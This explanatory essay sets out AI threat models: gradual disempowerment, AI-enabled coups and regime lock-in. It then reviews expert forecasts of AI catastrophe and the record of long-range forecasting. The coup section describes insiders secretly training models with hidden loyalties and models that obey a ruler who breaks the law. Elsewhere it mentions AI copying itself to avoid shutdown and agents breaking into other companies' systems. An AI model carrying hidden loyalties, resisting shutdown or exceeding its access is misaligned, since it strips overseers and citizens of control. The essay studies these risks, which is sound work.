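| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 150 |
| Revenue from wages | 18 | 15 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

A general strike would once have threatened most of this government's revenue, but now it would threaten only a tenth. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many of their governments tax citizens lightly and largely ignore them, although Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. AI could make a government even less dependent on its citizens than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and police.

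Culture could change in a similar way. People now get most of their beliefs and values from other people. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and serve as their advisers and companions, ideas will spread because they hold attention or suit the systems' owners. Some of those ideas might persuade people not to mind their loss of influence.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People with little income can't pay for much political campaigning. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has a reason to write laws that suit them, and voters who rely on those companies' systems for news may not object. Doing without powerful AI is also risky when other companies and countries are using it, as Christiano pointed out in his second lecture, according to BetaKit. Citizens might therefore be afraid to stop the process even if they see where it leads.

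No country has yet automated most of its work, so the evidence for this route comes from history and economic reasoning. The economic part of the argument is fairly convincing, because companies already replace workers when it is profitable. The claim that political rights would then weaken is much less certain.

Many people already have power without doing useful work. Shareholders control companies they have never visited, and pensioners are among the most influential voters in many democracies. If citizens own shares in AI companies, or tax them through an elected government, the law could keep citizens in charge after their labor has lost its value. They could also use AI advisers to watch over their interests. This would partly fill the gap in Amodei's hopeful case.

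The comparison with pensioners has a weakness, though. Most of the working people who pass and enforce the laws that protect pensioners expect to be old one day, but AI officials and police would not. Shareholders also need to understand a company to control it. If AI runs the company and writes its performance reports, shareholders may have the right to replace its managers but no way of knowing when they should. Law can preserve human control, but it would have to do so after people had lost most of their other means of making institutions obey the law.

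People could reverse gradual disempowerment in its early stages through ordinary politics, by taxing AI companies or reserving some decisions for humans. This would become harder as people lost income and influence, and there might never be an obvious moment to act.

### Concentrated power

A dictator could exploit the same declining need for people much more quickly. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how AI could make human helpers unnecessary.

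A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. An insider at an AI company might secretly train its models to serve his own ends. If those models helped train later ones, and armies and ministries adopted them, the hidden loyalty could spread through a government before anyone discovered it. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons and break into opponents' networks.

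Nobody has yet seized a country in this way. The threat is plausible mainly because developers can train models to behave as they choose in many respects, and outsiders find it hard to check what the developers have done. Anthropic treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate danger and judges the risk from its own models to be low. That judgment offers some reassurance about the threat from a lone employee, but less about the threat from a company's leaders, because a company can't credibly vouch for the people who run it.

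An AI-enabled coup in a large democracy is unlikely in the near future because several companies build advanced AI, armed forces are usually slow to trust new weapons, and a coup's opponents would have AI too. These obstacles would matter less if an intelligence explosion gave one group a few months' lead equivalent to years of ordinary progress.

### Lock-in

Many dictatorships fall, so one installed by a coup doesn't have to be permanent. Rulers die, their successors change course, and police officers stop obeying orders. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. A regime could then keep the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

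Their argument starts with the fact that computers can copy information exactly. A ruler's wishes become less clear after he dies, and each generation of officials interprets them differently. An AI system that understood those wishes could go on applying them to new situations, and other systems could check their decisions against an unaltered copy, so errors need not build up over time. Suppose the regime keeps three copies and compares them regularly, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular point between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail at the same point, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion.

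AI police and soldiers trained to be loyal would protect the regime from revolt. Foreign enemies could still threaten the regime unless it governed the whole world or had an overwhelming military advantage.

A regime could dominate the next century without lasting for millions of years. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 100 years is about 13%. If AI reduced the yearly chance of falling to 0.1%, its chance of lasting 100 years would rise to about 90%.

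Lock-in is difficult because the regime has to solve alignment so well that its AI systems stay loyal as they become more capable, and it has to do so before a rival defeats it. If the founder specified the systems' goals badly, copying would preserve that error too. Progress in preventing loss of control would make lock-in more likely, because a dictator who can't control his AI can't use it to stay in power.

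The same methods could protect a constitution with free elections, so lock-in isn't always bad. But whatever a regime locked in, later generations could change it only if the founders had allowed for change or a stronger force defeated the regime.

### How quickly each could happen

| | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment | Coup and lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI have to disobey its owners? | Yes | No | No |
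| Likely speed | Months or years once AI can greatly speed up AI research | Decades | Days or months for a coup, longer for lock-in |
| When people could still stop it | Before AI can overpower them | While they still have economic and political influence | While the regime still needs human helpers or has strong rivals |

Loss of control could happen quickly because a company can copy software and install a more capable model without rebuilding anything else. Christiano thinks there is already some risk over the next six to 12 months, but that much of the risk comes later. According to Mother Jones, even the people most worried about such extreme risks generally agree that the dangers are probably years away.

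Gradual disempowerment requires more changes. Companies have to reorganize, governments have to replace much of their staff, and people have to form new habits. Some of these changes may have to wait for a generation that grew up with AI. Even a 40-year wait would end well within the lifetime of a child born in 2026, and faster technological progress could shorten it.

A coup could be over in days, but the plotters would first need AI systems in the right parts of the army and government. Gradual disempowerment could put those systems there for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Fear of losing control of AI could also help the plotters if it led a government to move all advanced AI into one secure project. The AI would be easier to watch and harder to steal, but the people running the project would have sole access to the most powerful AI in the country.

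## What do experts and forecasters expect by 2050 and 2100?

Amodei's and Christiano's dates are each one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a much larger group. Since June 2025, it has asked the same people new questions about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in rounds it calls waves. Waves 8, 9 and 10, from April to July 2026, included questions about 2050 and 2100 and covered both the harm AI might do and the good it might bring.

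### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Most of those on the panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

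A survey of this kind can mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection bias among the usual weaknesses of expert surveys, along with sensitivity to question wording. On LEAP, 28% of the experts who replied had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. Asking the same people repeatedly also shows whether individuals have changed their minds.

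Most LEAP results describe "the median expert". For a quantity such as life expectancy, each expert gives the figure that they think the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The institute then ranks these figures and takes the middle one, which can hide a lot of disagreement. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% and another quarter put it above 81%.

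### When experts expect AGI

Wave 8 used a demanding definition of AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. A system that could replace every programmer and accountant but performed poorly as a judge would not count as AGI.

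The median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also say 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives a rough chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, AGI will probably arrive before a child born in 2026 turns 40, but probably not before the child turns 25. The heads of the leading AI companies expect it much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that they predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

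The panel has also raised its estimate of AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans. In Wave 8 the experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance on average, Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

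These are small shifts on a ten-point scale, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. But each point on the scale represents a large difference. As a group, the experts gave a 35% chance that within 14 years AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, which puts many of them close to the transformationalists.

### What slow and rapid progress would bring

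In Waves 9 and 10, respondents made forecasts under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The third scenario falls between these two.

Wave 9 (May 19 to June 10) covered risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Wave 10 (June 16 to July 7), the most recent, covered benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results.

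| Median expert's forecast | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

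The panel expects rapid progress to bring both larger gains and larger dangers, so optimists and pessimists could each quote its table accurately by choosing different rows. Americans would live ten years longer than under slow progress, and more than a million fewer people would die each year of three old diseases. The risk of a global catastrophe would be five times as high.

The experts expect much smaller gains than Amodei, who thinks people might live to 150. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and in the rapid forecast it rises by another 16 over the next 77 years. So even with AI as good as the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects it to rise only a little faster than it has since the Second World War. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would soon do much about the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll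 high.

The gap is wider still for poor countries. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Growth in emerging and developing economies would rise only to about 6%, from 4.4% in 2025. At the 20% growth in Amodei's dream scenario, an income of $2,000 would reach $12,400 in ten years. At 6%, that would take 31 years. Some panelists feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so that workers in poor ones could no longer use it to move into better jobs. The median expert still gives a one-in-ten chance that emerging and developing economies will be growing by at least 11% in 2050.

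The panel also doesn't expect people to feel much better. When the polling company Gallup asked people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average in 2025 was 5.44. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are only about 5.5 or 5.6, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Panelists pointed out that the score hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also expected the wealth to go to a few people, or foresaw a crisis of purpose like the one Bostrom tries to answer. But the average can stay flat even when lives improve greatly. For example, young children who die of malaria are never surveyed, so preventing their deaths may hardly change the average.

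The global catastrophe figures cover only some of the dangers pessimists describe. They would include an engineered pandemic that killed enough people and a violent AI takeover, but not a bloodless coup or gradual disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's closest question to those last two is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Two are now, China and Russia. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that it will reach four or more, which would mean that at least two of the eight large democracies had become authoritarian. That is a high probability for such a change within 14 years, though those countries would not necessarily stay authoritarian.

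Experts and superforecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely than global ones. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster says 70%. Forecasters most often expect such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

In Wave 9, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% under rapid AI progress, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, the AI risk is 2% and makes up about 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 7%. Subtracting the AI risk leaves about 5% in both cases, so the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from nuclear war or natural pandemics, as optimists hope it might. The subtraction is rough because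 some panelists thought AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe.

A crude comparison of deaths puts the gains and losses close together. The extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk by 2100, multiplied by 820 million deaths (10% of humanity), come to about 66 million expected deaths. If the 2050 gap in deaths from the three diseases lasted for 50 years, rapid progress would prevent about 58 million deaths. Both totals are too low, because a catastrophe could kill far more than 10% of humanity and longer lives would come from progress against many more than three diseases.

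The comparison also assumes that speed itself causes the difference between the columns. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why a conditional forecast doesn't establish this. A world with rapid AI progress by 2030 would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. For example, its governments may have chosen not to regulate, and its companies may have been racing each other. Some of the extra risk would then come from those choices, and slowing AI down without changing them might remove less than 8 points. Optimists and pessimists on the panel did agree that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is a reason to think speed itself matters.

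### How likely is a catastrophe overall?

Combining the two columns into one number requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If that chance is *q*, and we assume for simplicity that slow progress is the only alternative, the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) percent.

| Chance of rapid progress (*q*) | Calculation | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
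| 0.14 | 1.4 + 1.72 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 + 1 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 8 + 0.4 | 8.4% |

The lowest value comes from a survey of economists in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Someone who sees this autumn's mathematical results as a sign that rapid progress has begun might choose the highest value.

LEAP's first wave asked experts what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The figure is therefore not a value for *q*, just as a candidate's expected share of the vote is not her chance of winning. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, and that most of the rest will choose one other scenario, thinks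 rapid progress has almost no chance of being the panel's choice.

The formula is only an illustration, partly because it mixes medians. Each expert has her own view of both risks and of *q*, and the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. Take three imaginary experts:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |
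| Second expert | 50% | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |
| Third expert | 10% | 5% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |

Putting the three medians into the formula gives 6%, but the median of the experts' own overall risks is 9.2%. With other numbers, the formula's result could be too high instead of too low.

The formula also leaves out the middle scenario and treats everything short of rapid progress as slow. If the middle scenario's risk is between 2% and 10%, as seems likely, the totals are too low. The slow scenario describes AI only as of 2030. AI progress could be slow until then and still lead to AGI in 2045, so the 2% already includes some danger from very capable AI later in the century.

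Panelists gave all these answers before the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof is a reason to raise *q*, and the attack may be a reason to raise the risk in either scenario. But raising *q* from 0.14 to 0.8 less than triples the overall risk estimate. Other forecasters' estimates have differed by a factor of more than 100, so they must disagree about more than the pace of progress.

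### Why forecasters disagree about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute first measured the disagreement in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't show which group was right.

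These figures can't be compared directly with LEAP's. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on both projects, explains that the tournament asked about extinction separately from lesser catastrophes. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth of humanity, so someone could accept LEAP's 10% and still put the chance of extinction well below 1%.

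In April and May 2023 the institute tried to explain the gap. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptical of the danger, and had them read, argue and forecast together for eight weeks. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. The two groups show how much informed people can disagree, but neither is a representative sample of AI experts.

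According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the median concerned participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI risk was getting after GPT-4's release.

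The Forecasting Research Institute's study defined existential catastrophe narrowly. It counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over a large and rich population would not count. Someone who mainly fears that kind of lock-in could therefore agree with the skeptics' 0.12% estimate and still be very pessimistic about the century.

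Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The two groups also largely agree that capable AI is coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the disagreement is about events after 2030, so the next few years may not resolve it.

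The skeptics said that real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 provided some of that evidence, but the skeptics were looking for lethal technology or harmful power-seeking, and the break-ins were at most a mild case of the latter.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, halve the human population or push average well-being below 4 out of 10 within 1,000 years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly across the millennium. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was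 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

That difference in timing accounts for most of the disagreement about the next 50 to 100 years. A 30% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years from 2023 would come to about 2% by 2100. The skeptics may be nearly as worried about humanity's long-term future as the concerned group, yet fairly unworried about the lifetime of a child born today.

The groups' different dates reflect different ways of reasoning. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals on most continents died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted.

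The skeptics have a point about long arguments. If each of an argument's five steps has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 33% chance. But anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely partly on theory, because there is no past frequency to count. The concerned group also thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. If people must solve alignment, prevent theft and restrain every reckless competitor, the same multiplication lowers the estimated chance of survival. Which calculation applies depends on whether AI would normally be safe without special effort, and the two groups had no agreed way to test that.

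They disagreed less about what to do. Several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### What the public expects

LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, weighted to match the US population. This group expects less change from AI than the experts do. In Wave 8, they rated its importance by 2040 at 7.25 on average, closer to credit cards than to electricity and almost unchanged since 2025. They put the chance of a major AI-caused harm event by 2050 at 35%, little more than half the experts' figure.

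Yet the public is also less hopeful. Among the public, 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions. Many ordinary Americans therefore belong near the bottom right of the earlier table of four positions, where AI changes society about as much as past technologies did and the change is mostly bad. Their pessimism differs from Christiano's in that a lower chance of AI takeover would do little to relieve it.

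About two-thirds of both the public and the experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as do about half of the superforecasters. Amodei suggested that relationships would give people most of their meaning once AI had taken over their work. If these forecasts are right, AI could weaken that source of meaning just as people come to depend on it more.

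## How reliable are forecasts that reach decades ahead?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but people in the 1920s predicted the effects of science a century ahead, and many of their dates have now passed.

### Haldane, Russell and Keynes

In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, first given as a talk in Cambridge in 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1924) took seriously the fear that machines would eventually push humans aside, but he expected biology to transform life, largely for the better. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that he had seen too much of governments to agree. He feared that science would strengthen dominant groups instead of making people happy. Six years later, during a global slump, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) wrote about life a century ahead in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*.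 Many people thought rapid progress was over, but Keynes disagreed.

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | Medicine almost ends infectious disease worldwide | Soon after 1958 | Wrong. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria still kill millions |
| Haldane | An artificial womb produces a baby | 1951 | Wrong |
| Haldane | Sugar and starch cost about as little as sawdust | 2023 | Wrong |
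| Haldane | Windmills power England, with hydrogen as the store | About 2323 | Wind power came early, large hydrogen stores have not |
| Russell | Governments become still more powerful | About 1974 | Mostly right |
| Russell | Birth control stops population growth in most "white nations" | About 1974 | Partly right. Birth rates had fallen far enough in several countries, but most populations were still growing |
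| Keynes | Living standards reach four to eight times their 1930 level | 2030 | Right |
| Keynes | A 15-hour working week | 2030 | Wrong so far |

Haldane understood that biology would matter, but most of his dates were far too early. The University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis* notes that he imagined in vitro fertilization about 55 years before the first such birth in 1978. He also expected pregnancy to move outside the body. Next Nature's *1923 term ectogenesis coined* (2017) describes his imagined England of 2073, where more than 70% of babies come from artificial wombs.

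He sometimes predicted an outcome correctly but was wrong about its cause. He thought fertilizer and crossbreeding could do little more to raise wheat yields, so he imagined an alga that would enrich the soil and double harvests. No such alga appeared, but fertilizer and plant breeding have more than tripled the world's wheat yields since 1960.

Haldane underestimated how quickly energy would change. He allowed 400 years for a change to wind power, which already generates more than a quarter of Britain's electricity. He also doubted that nuclear power could ever pay, but Britain opened a commercial-scale nuclear power station in 1956. A reader who adjusted all his forecasts on the assumption that futurists expect too much too soon would have improved the medical ones but made the energy ones worse.

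Russell's forecasts are harder to score because he gave few dates and said that part of his essay only suggested possibilities. He expected governments to sterilize people they considered unfit, and Germany began doing so on a huge scale in 1934. He also expected those who controlled weapons and raw materials to keep democracy in form only. The dictatorships of the 1930s fit that forecast, but by 1974 West Germany, Italy and Japan were stable democracies. His worst forecast was that white nations would become so outnumbered that their own foreign soldiers would probably exterminate them. Birth rates have instead fallen in almost every part of the world. His central claim, that science helps powerful people do whatever they already want, has no date, and nobody has refuted it.

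Keynes thought the age of invention had already raised living standards in Europe and the United States about fourfold, according to The Elysian's *Economic possibilities for our grandchildren (re-visited)*. The lower end of his forecast only required the same increase over another century. His range implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. You On AI Field Guide's *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* credits him with "uncanny precision".

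The forecast about work failed even though its economic premise was right. Keynes wrote, in a passage reproduced in etan's *Reading Room*, that three hours a day would satisfy most people's need to work. Private-sector employees in the United States still average about 34 hours a week, so their hours would have to fall by more than half in four years to match his forecast. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the gains from higher productivity since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. This can't be the whole explanation, because many well-off people could afford a 15-hour week and don't choose one. Keynes predicted what people could buy much more accurately than what they would want. Forecasts of how people will live once AI can do their work require predicting what they will want.

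### Checking forecasts by the hundred

Three writers are too few to support a general rule. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called each one "very likely" by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast passed if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

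Fewer than half of the forecasts passed, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields. The experts gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the spread of computers through business. The forecasts they rated among the worst included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright suggests that computing may have been easier to predict because of steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of its effects on medicine or war, which also depend on other fields.

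Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list, but about 45% of the list came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant a weaker claim than their wording suggests. He points to a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have offered even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

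Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a broader collection of 435 forecasts from 16 documents, covering technology, population, economics, energy and other subjects. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead. A forecast usually counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

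By that rule, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best among the methods with a large sample, at 48%, and those based on expert opinion did worst, at 16%. Population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time and economic ones only 18%. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method was better than guessing. The statistical test supports only the weaker claim that there is no good evidence that any method was worse than guessing. The low score for expert opinion comes almost entirely from one report published in 1964, so it may reflect problems with that report rather than with expert forecasts in general.

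Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as forecasts of ten, but the scoring rule allowed a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast. The similar success rates therefore don't mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study of old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he warns against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study marked the forecast as a failure because the figure had reached 55% in 1985, too early to count as correct. Muehlhauser also found that old forecasts rarely came with probabilities and that forecasters seldom planned to check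 them.

### Are futurists any good?

Because of the same problems, two careful readers can reach opposite conclusions. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted to test people who were not famous for being right, so he asked a research company to score predictions in the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. On predictions at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%.

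Karnofsky leaves ambiguous predictions out of these percentages. Counting them as failures reduces the scores to 35%, 40% and 28%. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so the scorers generally filled in the author's average. He didn't score confidence, because he wanted to know whether people could make interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of being right. Asimov could, for example when he predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in preparation. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, and his easy successes included the prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

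The engineer Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found them much worse. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% accuracy, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon at 10%. These scores cover only specific predictions. Luu thinks Dixon's general picture was much better than that of most futurists, but this doesn't change Dixon's score.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on how his predictions are scored. His supporters claim 86% accuracy, which includes 12 predictions they call "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu checked the Wikipedia list they cited and arrived at 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which cover predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In these, his predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to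 one.

Luu attributes Kurzweil's errors to his habit of assuming that progress speeds up everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a full year. Luu found that American life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years annually. Extending that measured trend would have given a more accurate forecast, so Kurzweil's failures don't contradict Mullins's finding that forecasts from numerical trends did relatively well.

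Luu also looked for better forecasters, but he chose them from memory, which could easily favor people he remembered for being right. The ones he found knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Karnofsky thinks current work on AI has a similar advantage over Asimov's predictions, because researchers have spent thousands of hours weighing the arguments. He is not a neutral judge, since he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Both sets of scores are evidence against calling any particular future inevitable. But Karnofsky's argument requires much less certainty, since people should prepare for a forecast of great danger if it has even Heinlein's chance of being right.

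### Twenty-five years of world politics

A fairer test would collect probabilities in advance and wait. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this in 1988 and 1997, asking forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. After the last 25-year questions came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

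They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| | Specialists | Other forecasters |
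|---|---|---|
| Average error on nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Average error on borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons beat both the other forecasters and a formula that was given the actual rate of such changes in advance. When they thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones as forecasts reached further ahead. If those rates continued, border forecasts would be no better than a coin toss at a little more than 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts would still be better than one at 100.

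These results show that some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. But the groups were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock had also picked things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI does not change slowly, so forecasts about it may be more like those about borders than those about nuclear weapons.

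The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and its estimates for the full century can't be scored until 2097. The specialists have done better so far because they thought nuclear war less likely in the first 25 years. A single nuclear war would have reversed the result. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for disaster forecasts, which penalizes false reassurance more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a disaster happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but the second person's logarithmic penalty is twice the first's.

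### Recent forecasts about AI

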